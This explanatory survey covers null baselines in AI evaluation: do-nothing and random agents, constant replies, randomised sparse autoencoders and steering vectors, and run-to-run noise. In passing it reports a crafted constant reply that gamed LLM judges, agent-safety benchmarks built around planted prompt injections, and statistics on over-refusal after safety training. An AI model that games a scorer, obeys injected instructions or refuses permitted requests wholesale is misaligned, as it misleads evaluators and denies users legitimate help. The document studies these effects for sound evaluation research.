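On several published benchmarks, random, constant or do-nothing systems have matched or beaten real models, even though a system with no skill should finish at the bottom. This usually happens because the scoring rewards inaction or a single fixed answer. Measuring these systems' scores takes little compute because they don't need a language model.

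### Doing nothing

τ-bench tests AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using tools, on customer service for an airline and a retailer. Some of its tasks are impossible on purpose. For example, a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise that the rules forbid it. The scoring program compares the final database with the correct one, which in these tasks is the database the agent started with. An agent that does nothing therefore passes.

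Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks were impossible, so an agent that does nothing passes them. Its 38% on the airline tasks is higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The GPT-4o agent may still have had skill. It could have passed more than half of the 62% of airline tasks that the do-nothing agent fails, and handled the impossible tasks badly. A single pass rate can't distinguish this from passing mostly through inaction, but separate rates for possible and impossible tasks could.

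Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found that an empty run passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%, because those five require neither a change to the database nor any particular reply. The nonzero score came from the choice of tasks, not the scoring program, which in their probe gave full marks to a correct run and zero to the same run with one corrupted database entry.

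Zhu and colleagues studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks and wrote a checklist for benchmark designers, which includes checks against guessing and trivial changes. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks that span several online services, applies the checklist and reports that an agent that sends one fixed reply and uses no tools passes 0 of 397 tasks.

Designers can also add tasks that defeat a fixed strategy. *SentinelBench* (2026) tests agents that wait for an event, such as a new message. An agent could pass many of these tasks by always announcing the event just before time runs out. The benchmark therefore includes 20 tasks in which the event never happens, which an agent passes only if it is still working or watching at the end.

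### Random agents and simple scripts

Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CogArena*, measured a chance floor and used it to repair their benchmark. Agents take part in ten psychology experiments through a web browser. The scoring has three levels: whether the agent finished, how accurate it was, and whether its data show patterns typical of people, such as remembering the start of a list better than the middle. Fernandez and colleagues ran each experiment ten times with a program that presses random valid keys. The program averaged 1.000 out of 1 for completion, 0.159 for accuracy and 0.184 for human patterns. Its combined score was 31.3 out of 100, with about half of those points coming from finishing.

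In an early run, a random agent passed some criteria too easily. One criterion required only that the agent cooperate at least once in a repeated game, which a random player almost always does. The revised version requires it to cooperate more than half the time after its opponent has cooperated. Fernandez and colleagues also tightened two criteria in another task and dropped a third. In the final version, the random agent passed 15 of 384 pattern tests, or 3.9%, which is about the rate expected by chance from tests at the 5% level.

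Real models sometimes scored below this floor. Of the four inexpensive models in the main study, one had a combined score of 26.4 because it abandoned many experiments early. In a foraging task, all four scored below the random agent because they almost never left a patch of food, even when moving on would have yielded more. A model can therefore score below chance by consistently following a bad policy.

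A script can also score well if the software around a model does most of the task. Zhang and colleagues studied ComtradeBench, which tests whether models can collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Two leading models each scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The surrounding software retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. The scoring program checked only the form of the submission, so a correctly formatted submission with no records scored 0.65 out of 1, and invented records scored the same as correct ones. When Zhang and colleagues left the software's steps to the models and checked the content of the records, average scores ranged from 0 to 0.974.

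Constant answers can also win when a language model does the judging. In 2024, a fixed reply unrelated to the instructions reached an 86.5% length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general helpfulness, and got top scores on two similar benchmarks. Researchers had crafted the reply to exploit the judges, so its scores reflect a flaw in the judges rather than luck. An ordinary constant reply, such as a polite refusal, would be the right way to estimate a chance floor.

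### An audit of four agent-safety benchmarks

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues audited four benchmarks that developers might use to choose a safe model for an agent. They ran the benchmarks' official code once on each of up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Test size in the audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R-Judge | Labels records of agents' past actions as safe or unsafe | 571 records |
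| InjecAgent | Uses tools whose output contains planted instructions | 300 items |
| AgentHarm | Receives harmful tasks that take several steps | 44 tasks |
| AgentDojo | Does office tasks while outsiders try to misdirect it | 100 items |

R-Judge's main metric is F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of records labelled unsafe that really are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe. F1 is their harmonic mean:

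F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Consider a system that answers "unsafe" every time, on a test where a share π of the records is unsafe. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. It labels everything unsafe, so its precision is simply π. Substituting these values gives

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and the constant answer scores 0.690. Of the 21 models with valid results, five scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. The constant answer's score rises with the share of unsafe records, and would be 0.947 on a test where 90% were unsafe.

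Even above the floor, models with similar F1 scores could make very different errors. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records, the best rate among the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, but it missed many unsafe ones and had an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, recognised only 4% of the safe records. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that it caught nearly every unsafe one, which gives it an F1 of about 0.70.

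Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, clearly separates the two models. It was 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B, while a system that always gives the same answer gets 0.5. Reporting only the success rate on safe records would be misleading, because a system that always answers "safe" would get a perfect score.

The audit's second main result is that a correlation found on a few models can vanish on a larger set. The rank correlation mentioned earlier, between recognising safe records on R-Judge and avoiding harmful tasks on AgentHarm, was −0.64 on seven models and +0.02 on 18. Wang and colleagues also drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, and a quarter of these sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Chance would produce a similar share, since two unrelated rankings of seven items have a correlation that large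 about a quarter of the time. They have one of at least 0.64 in either direction about one time in seven.

The correlation between the success rate on safe records and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell, from 0.85 on the first nine models to 0.16 on 20 models. When Wang and colleagues resampled the test items, the models' rankings on each benchmark barely changed, so the number of items probably didn't cause this instability.

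Estimates like these are rough even with 18 models. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models were removed. Wang and colleagues found no clear link between any of the three safety scores and success on ordinary customer-service tasks after adjusting for general knowledge. But with so few models, they could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.6. Only five models completed AgentDojo, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

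### How refusal can win a safety test

A system that does nothing fails most capability tests but gets a perfect score on the many safety tests that measure only the absence of harm. For example, a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%, which no real defence can beat. This is a more serious problem than a high chance floor, because the null baseline ranks first.

When researchers use AgentHarm alone, an agent can score well by doing nothing. Wang and colleagues defined its safety score as one minus the share of each harmful task that the agent completed. An agent that does nothing should therefore score about 1, while the best of the 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.89. An agent that tries to cause harm and fails also counts as safe, so a high score can reflect incompetence as well as restraint.

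Scores on InjecAgent also depend on how invalid responses are counted. Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid response to only 116 of the 300 items, and it resisted the planted instructions in 32% of those. If every invalid response counted as safe, its score would rise to 74%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 71%, and a system that produced only gibberish would score 100%. If every invalid response counted as a successful attack, Llama-3.1-8B would score 12%.

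How a benchmark scores refusals can change its chance floor just as much. *MemRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for long-running agents, normally counts a refusal as a failure, but an alternative rule counts it as a pass in two risk categories where refusing is the safe response. Switching to that rule would take an agent that always refuses from failing every case in those categories to passing every case. The release includes both sets of scores.

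### A random agent as the yardstick for harm

MACHIAVELLI is a set of 134 text-based games in which players can gain points by lying, stealing or killing. Each choice is labeled with its harms. An agent's harm score is its harm as a percentage of the harm done by an agent that chooses at random, so the random agent scores 100 and a lower score means less harm.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses ten of the games to test a way of steering agents without retraining them. The method combines the agent's own preferences with classifiers' predictions of which choices involve a given harm.

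| Agent | Game points | Ethical violations (random = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained only to score points | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 |
| Language model with an ethical prompt | 12.4 | 97 |
| Steered at half strength | 15.6 | 100 |
| Steered at full strength | 11.9 | 95 |

Full-strength steering has the fewest violations of any method in this table, at 95 compared with 162 for the agent trained only to score points, but it does about as well as random play on both violations and points. One reason is that at full strength the classifiers make every decision, so the agent no longer uses anything it learned about winning. The agent trained with a penalty for harm commits only 6% more violations than the random agent and earns more than twice as many points.

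Steering did reduce the harms it targeted, but totals across all kinds of violation mostly hide this. The two steering rows average agents that were each steered away from one kind of violation. The agent steered away from killing killed about half as often as the random agent, and the one steered away from deception deceived about a third less.

Random behaviour isn't a neutral standard in every environment. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that random actions do almost nothing in the building game Minecraft but could be very destructive elsewhere, so it rejects the random agent as a general reference point for harm. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a test of how agents get along with others, a random agent beat every other agent in one cooking scenario because it stayed out of its competent partners' way. In another scenario, the random agent did so badly that every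 trained agent looked good by comparison.

Dividing by a random agent's score can also distort the scale. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), an early video game benchmark, gives the example of Freeway, where random play scores close to 0, so learning agents with 10 to 20 points had relative scores in the thousands. In Asteroids, no learning agent did better than random play. It is safer to report the random agent's raw score next to the others, so readers can see both the gap and the scale.

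### Pairing safety with usefulness

The usual remedy for the refusal problem is to test each system on harmless requests as well. Suppose a system ignores the content of requests and refuses a share q of them. It correctly refuses a share q of the harmful requests and correctly answers a share 1 − q of the harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy is

(q + 1 − q) / 2 = 0.5

A system that always refuses, one that never refuses and one that tosses a coin all score 0.5 on balanced accuracy, so no choice of q, the probability of refusing, gives an advantage. Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned, the two defences that stopped every attack but refused all 250 harmless prompts, would also score 0.5. Balanced accuracy treats missed attacks and refusals of harmless prompts as equally serious. Developers who disagree with that weighting can report the two error rates side by side, which exposes blanket refusal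 just as well.

Attack success rates don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. *STAR-S* (2026) measured this for a reasoning model before and after applying each of seven safety methods. The original model refused 12.9% of harmless prompts. The rates for the seven methods ranged from 7.3% to 32.9%, so one method more than doubled unnecessary refusals. Four others were within about two percentage points of the original model. With around 550 prompts, a difference that small could easily be due to chance, so refusal rates need error bars too.

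Safety training can also make an agent refuse harmless requests. *SafeSearch* (2025) trained web-search agents to avoid harmful answers, then tested them on 300 harmless prompts that look suspicious. The agent refused 5.4% of these prompts before training and fewer than 15% after the standard training. A version trained without a reward for helpfulness refused more than twice as often as the standard one.

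The harmless prompts need to resemble harmful ones, because otherwise a crude keyword filter could pass both halves of the test. Wang and colleagues used XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words, to check whether blanket refusal explained their AgentHarm results. Claude 3 Haiku, which had the second-highest AgentHarm score of the 18 models, refused 60% of these harmless prompts. Across 17 models, though, AgentHarm scores had almost no correlation with unnecessary refusal (−0.01). This suggests that blanket refusal wasn't the main explanation, but 17 models are too few to be sure.

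For agents, the second metric can be success at legitimate tasks. AgentDojo records both whether the agent resisted an attack and whether it completed its assigned task, so an agent that does nothing gets credit only for resisting the attack. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) instead classifies refusals. When fixed rules can't decide, a language model judges whether a policy or the situation justified the refusal. This avoids penalising justified caution but makes the result depend on the judge's accuracy.

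### Comparing systems above the floor

Comparing many systems with a chance floor can't show whether the best one is better than the rest. If each of the 24 equal defences in the running example refused 5% of harmless prompts, its true balanced accuracy would be 0.875, far above the 0.5 of a system that ignores its input. All 24 would easily beat the floor, but the winner's lead would still be due to luck.

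CogArena's results show the same limit with real models. In sessions with enough data to measure human patterns, all four models had average combined scores well above the random agent's 31.3. Gemini 3 Flash led with 58.7 and kept first place in all 2,000 resamplings of the repeated runs. The other three scored 50.7, 48.3 and 45.7, but the order of the last two reversed when Fernandez and colleagues included every session. Settling that order would take more runs of the models, because more runs of the random agent would only measure the floor more precisely.

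## Do interpretability and steering methods beat randomised copies of themselves?

These methods usually beat their randomised copies, but sometimes by very little, and the size of the lead depends on what the copies keep from the original. The random and do-nothing systems in the previous section test whether a benchmark rewards systems without skill. A randomised copy tests the narrower claim that a method works because of the particular information it contains, so it has to match the method in everything else, including sparsity and strength. For example, a method meant to make a model more honest might push the model's internal state in an "honesty" direction. Its copy pushes just as hard in a random direction. If the copy does equally well, the choice of direction doesn't explain the result. If the copy pushed less hard, it might score lower only because its push was weaker.

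### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites these activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as legal terms or expressions of kindness.

The encoder half of the network works out which features are present. The decoder half stores a direction for each feature and adds up the active ones to rebuild the activation. In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made randomised copies by restricting one half and training the other as usual:

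- The frozen decoder gives every feature a random direction that training can't change.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but training can turn each one by up to about 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).
- The frozen encoder fixes at random what each feature responds to, and training adjusts only its threshold and the decoder.

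"Frozen" here refers to values that stay fixed during training, so these copies are not frozen controls.

The table shows results for one common autoencoder design on activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
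| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also scored interpretability. One language model described what each feature responds to, and a second used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate the feature. The trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the best randomised copy 0.87. In their other two headline comparisons, the trained autoencoder scored 0.72 against 0.69 on probing and 0.72 against 0.73 on causal editing. Each comparison uses the copy that did best on that metric, which slightly favours the copies, and no single copy matched the trained autoencoder on every metric.

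Some of these gaps look different when measured against chance. In the probing test, researchers pick the one feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and train a simple classifier on it. Guessing scores 0.5, so the frozen decoder's lead over chance was 87% as large as the trained version's. One reason is the winner's curse, since some of the dictionary's 73,728 features will match a concept by luck even if their directions are random.

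Causal editing tests whether changing features can make a model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. A failed copy on another model, Llama-3-8B, supports this. It explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on probing, yet it got 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained version. The frozen decoder's 0.55 in the table is therefore only 0.05 above the floor, about a quarter of the trained version's lead over it.

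The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained version on causal editing, but it isn't a pure null baseline. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that its directions have almost no chance of aligning fully with any given concept. Partial alignment is much easier, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learned information. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, most of the performance remained. The causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

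Repeated training runs also show that trained autoencoders can reliably outperform randomised copies even when their scores are close. Korznikov and colleagues compared the two across two autoencoder designs and three model layers, using three random seeds each. The trained versions scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Three seeds give little power to detect small differences, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of a tie. In probing, the trained version led the best copy by 0.002 in one setting and by 0.077 in another.

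Korznikov and colleagues then tested whether four autoencoder designs could recover a known list of 3,200 features from artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 features from the list. They found that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without learning the right features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7–9%, chiefly the most common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none, though those three still explained about 67% of the variance.

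The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real concepts. TopK's advantage also didn't carry over to real activations, where its randomised copies remained competitive. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method. They recommend training the three randomised copies alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each metric.

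### Autoencoders on random networks

Another null leaves the autoencoder intact and randomises the model it is meant to explain. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. The interpretability scores for the trained and random versions were similar in many settings, and overlapped on the largest model. Scores fell to near chance when every occurrence of a word got a fresh random code, so the metric could still detect a complete lack of structure.

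A random network can produce understandable features because text has structure before any model processes it. If the same word always enters the network as the same code, its activations stay recognisable through random layers, and a feature that responds to that word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different words. In trained models, features became less tied to single words in later layers, while in random models they mostly continued to respond to one word or a few. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference because a clear description of "the word *the*" scores as well as a clear description of an abstract idea.

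Defenders of sparse autoencoders can draw several arguments from this work. Heap and colleagues note that a random network still preserves, and perhaps amplifies, the structure of its input, and an autoencoder may be describing that computation correctly. They also don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models. They cite earlier studies that found clear differences between trained and random networks for chess-playing models and single-layer language models. In their own results, the gap was wider for small models than for large ones.

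Another defence is that tests of single features are unfair because features may carry meaning in groups. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by letting the probe use five features instead of one. The trained versions still beat the best randomised copies by only 3.0% to 7.9%. Even if the defence were right, it would weaken the case for labelling and editing individual features, one of the method's main uses.

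Some metrics do distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, June 2026) tested autoencoders for image models, using photographs in which people had labelled attributes such as a striped belly on a bird. One of its metrics measures how well features match these labels. The other uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute, and checks whether the matched features switch on when the attribute appears and off when it disappears. An untrained autoencoder and random activations both scored clearly lower than trained autoencoders on the first metric, and nearly zero on the second.

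Three metrics from earlier work were less reliable. One barely distinguished trained from untrained autoencoders, another distinguished them on only one of two datasets, and the third scored untrained autoencoders higher than trained ones. Klotz and colleagues also found that untrained autoencoders matched more labels by chance as their dictionaries grew, so they subtract the untrained autoencoders' score before comparing dictionary sizes.

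These findings don't contradict those of Korznikov and colleagues, because the nulls are different. In an untrained autoencoder, neither the encoder nor the decoder has learned anything, while the frozen-decoder null has a fully trained encoder. The untrained autoencoder is therefore easier to beat, and it isn't known whether the new metrics would separate fully trained autoencoders from those with a frozen decoder. The metrics also depend on human labels, and Klotz and colleagues tested them only on images.

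### Three kinds of random steering

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to make a behaviour such as flattery more or less likely. They usually compute the vector using contrastive activation addition, recording activations for pairs of examples, one with the behaviour and one without, and averaging the differences.

Almost any large steering vector will change what a model does, so a test has to show whether the vector's specific direction matters. In *SteerCheck* (August 2026), Luo, Liang and Xuan tested a direction meant to stop Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, from agreeing with users who are wrong. They scaled every real and random vector to change the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. This is fairer than using vectors of equal length, because a model may be much more sensitive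 to some directions than to others.

The comparison used 320 directions from each of three null families. Random directions match the real steering direction only in strength. Directions in the main activation subspace match its strength and also lie within the eight dimensions in which the model's activations vary most. Sign-randomised directions are computed from the same example pairs as the real direction, using the same averaging procedure, but a coin toss decides which example in each pair counts as showing the behaviour.

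The real direction shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 on a log-odds scale. The last column of this table gives the standard deviation of the cosine similarity between the null directions and the real one.

| Null family | Effect that 5% of draws exceeded | Draws that beat the real direction | Spread of similarity to the real direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.01 |
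| Main activation subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 |

Luo and colleagues calculate the p-value as (1 + number of draws at least as good as the real direction) / (1 + number of draws) and set a threshold of 1%. The direction passes against the first two families, where the p-value is 1/321, or about 0.9% after adjustment for testing three families. The same direction on the same model fails against the sign-randomised family, where the p-value is 5/321, or 1.6%.

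The sign-randomised family is hard to beat because many of its members closely resemble the real direction. About a quarter had a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the four that beat the real direction had similarities between 0.80 and 0.93. In a simplified case where the differences in all the pairs lie along a single line, reversing some of them can only shorten the average or reverse its direction. Every sign-randomised direction, once rescaled to the required strength, would then be either the real direction or its opposite.

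Real differences are more varied, so the overlap is partial. Let d₁ to dₙ be the differences for the n pairs, and let u be a vector of length 1 along the real direction. The standard deviation of the similarity is then roughly

A = (root mean square of dᵢ · u) / (root mean square length of dᵢ)

The component of a sign-randomised average along u is typically the numerator divided by √n, and the average's total length is roughly the denominator divided by √n. The √n cancels in the ratio, so collecting more pairs doesn't remove the overlap. For the direction in the table, A is 0.61 and the measured spread is 0.58. Luo and colleagues simulated the spread for 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour and got values between 0.44 and 0.92.

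Despite this overlap, the test has the right false positive rate if the two examples in each pair are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. But it only measures whether the correct labels work better than random labels that often recreate much of the same direction, so failing it is weak evidence that the direction is meaningless.

Passing a test against purely random directions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Those directions averaged an effect of 1.12, or 26% of the real effect, even though they had almost no similarity to the real direction. Across all 960 draws, directions with a similarity of only about 0.3 had 73% of the real effect on average. These draws pool families that differ in other ways, so they don't prove that similarity caused the effect, but they do show that many other directions also worked.

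Luo and colleagues also required a direction's seventh-worst result among the 128 test items to beat each of the three null families, and the real direction failed against all three. This failure is hard to interpret because they don't know how often a useful direction would pass. A direction that steers models from English to French passed both parts of the test in two models, so passing is possible.

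### A study of 109 steering settings

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, November 2026) reported a much clearer advantage for real directions. The study covered seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the layer and strength of each push on one set of examples and then fixed them, which produced 109 distinct settings. On separate test examples, the real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144). The average gain on the selection examples was 0.125, so the winner's curse was negligible.

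Raj's controls were random directions of the same length, random directions that disturbed unrelated text by the same amount, and directions with shuffled labels. Their average gains were close to zero. The shuffled-label directions are built like SteerCheck's sign-randomised family, whose upper end was almost as effective as the real direction.

The two results are compatible because Raj's main comparison uses averages. Randomisation is as likely to produce a given direction as its opposite. If one raises the probability of an answer and the other lowers it by a similar amount, they cancel, so the random directions average about zero even if many of them have large effects. Raj also steered each behaviour both up and down, so a general drift towards one answer would count as a gain in one case and a loss in the other.

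The near-zero averages therefore rule out that a push of this strength produces the gain whatever its direction. They don't show that the real direction is better than the best random ones. That depends on the upper end of each null family, and Raj had only 20 draws per family at each setting. By the formula above, even a direction that beats all 20 has a p-value of 1/21, or 4.8%. Adjusting for three families, as Luo and colleagues did, would raise this to 14%, so no single setting could pass at the 5% level. If real directions were no better than the draws, about five of the 109 would still beat all 20 by luck, on average. Raj therefore treats comparisons with the upper end of each family as descriptive, not as significance tests.

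### What random directions can't rule out

A steering direction can beat every random direction and still not control what researchers think it controls. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built directions from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then kept the directions fixed and changed which letter went with which meaning.

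With the original letters, steering shifted the models' preference towards the target answers by 4.63 points more than random directions did. In one rearrangement, the shift towards the original letters was still 3.00, but the shift towards the intended meanings was −0.33. Steering followed the letters more than the meanings in all five rearrangements, though on another dataset, of moral judgements, it followed the meanings more. Gao and colleagues needed new versions of the questions as controls, because random directions have no systematic link to either the letters or the meanings and so can't show which of them steering follows.

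Luo and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they tested steering against flattery on 64 facts, once with a user who was wrong about the fact and once with one who was right. Steering improved the answers to users who were wrong in all four combinations of model and scoring method. In three of the four, it also worsened the answers to users who were right, as a general tendency to contradict people would.

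### The dead salmon argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first published in December 2025, offers a general explanation for results like these. Correcting for the number of locations tested was a simple remedy for the false positives in the dead salmon's brain scan.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses BERT, an older language model, after randomising all its weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several internal measurements correlated with whether the review was positive, though the network had learned nothing. A correction for multiple tests would remove most such correlations. But a simple classifier trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, and this effect is real, because the words of a review carry information about its sentiment and some of that information survives the random layers. The classifier's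 success therefore doesn't show that the network had learned to recognise sentiment.

Correcting for multiple tests therefore addresses only one source of false findings. The paper argues that a deeper problem is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Its smallest example is a network with two internal units, A and B, that each copy an input of 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 if either unit is 1.

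1. Researchers switch off B. The output still equals the input, so they conclude that A does the work.
2. Other researchers switch off A. The output again equals the input, so they conclude that B does the work.
3. Both explanations predict the network's normal behaviour perfectly. More data of the same kind can't decide between them, and neither can a preference for simpler explanations, because the two are equally simple.
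4. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which an explanation based only on B can't account for. Forcing B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way. Only the explanation with both units is left.

A smaller p-value would not have helped in the first three steps, and it took a different experiment in the fourth to settle the question. Finding the right experiment is much harder in a large network because researchers don't know in advance where the duplicate pathways are.

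How serious this is depends on what the explanation is for. Either single-unit explanation could be used to predict normal behaviour, but finding the algorithm the network really uses takes evidence that rules out the alternatives. The paper favours judging explanations by their usefulness, and argues that usefulness should also be tested against null baselines. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

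### How the choice of null decides the verdict

The same paper tested the effect of changing only the null. It trained simple classifiers on BERT's activations to predict the sentiment of film reviews, and compared them with guessing and with classifiers trained on the activations of 100 randomised copies of the network. Classifiers on every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than those trained on the randomised copies. In a second task, identifying parts of speech, only classifiers on the middle layers beat those trained on the copies.

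A third task was to predict the location of places from their names, using a small language model. The randomised copies kept the model's learned word embeddings and had random values only in later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and about 38% could still be explained after the random layers. By its final layers, the trained model did significantly better than the copies. A comparison with guessing is also valid, but it tests whether the network as a whole encodes geography, whereas the comparison with these copies tests what the later layers add to the embeddings.

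A null that keeps too little of the real method makes almost any method look good, as purely random steering directions can. If a null keeps some of the information under test, it can make a useful method look worthless, which is a risk with both sign-randomised directions and the soft-frozen decoder. Researchers can check how much of that information a new null keeps by reporting how similar the randomised copies are to the real method, as Luo and colleagues did.

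A ranking of many methods has to use the same null for all of them. A steering method that beats random directions isn't necessarily better than one that narrowly fails to beat sign-randomised directions. Randomised copies added to the ranking as decoys need the same care, because real methods can easily beat weak decoys.

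## How often does an unchanged model appear to improve or get worse?

How often an unchanged model appears to improve or get worse depends on whether researchers count individual items or compare average scores. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave an unchanged language model the same 200 maths problems twice, and 15 of its answers (7.5%) switched between right and wrong. Such changes mostly cancel out in an average score, but not completely. On a popular coding benchmark, two runs of the same AI agent differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time.

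Frozen controls measure these changes. Unlike a randomised copy, a frozen control leaves the method out altogether and repeats only the evaluation.

### Where the noise comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 13% and 24% of prompts got different labels with different seeds at temperature 1, and between 5% and 12% did at temperature 0.

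The unstable prompts were mostly borderline requests. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the prompts about copyrighted material had no label that covered at least 80% of the responses, while every prompt about self-harm had one. Two safety tests of the same size can therefore have very different amounts of noise.

Answers vary at temperature 0 because computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the result. On a typical computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

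*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, reports that a model asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 gave 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the order of additions was made independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this fix raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. The fix makes results repeatable, but a trivial change to the model or prompt could still change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

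The judge that grades the responses also adds noise. Larsen found 154 prompts to which one model gave identical responses five times, and the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of them. That judge ran at its default temperature, but lowering the temperature only partly solves the problem. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), reducing it from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for another.

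Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four judges compare chatbots' answers ten times at temperature 0. The main judge changed about 5% of its verdicts, and the rates for all four ranged from 0.13% to about 10%. The main judge's errors averaged out enough that its set of top-ranked models never changed, but the two noisiest judges changed their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs. Ayyagari recommends running a judge at least five times.

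When a method trains a model, the seed also affects the training, which adds more noise. Xu and colleagues trained a model three times with the same method and data, and its accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. A frozen control can't reveal this variation because it involves no training. Seeds affect fairness scores too, as the next section describes.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much results varied on five tasks, including image classification, when they changed one source of randomness at a time. The choice of training and test examples caused the most variance, generally more than twice as much as the model's random starting values. The total variation was about as large as typical published improvements. In simulations, comparing two methods by one run of each gave false positives about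 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements.

### Nine losses and six gains without training

*Phantom Gains* examines self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Researchers in this field increasingly report which problems a model gains and loses, since an average can hide both. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in several ways:

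- STaR keeps the model's answers that match the known solution and trains on those.
- Majority-vote training keeps answers that agree with the most common of the model's own eight attempts.
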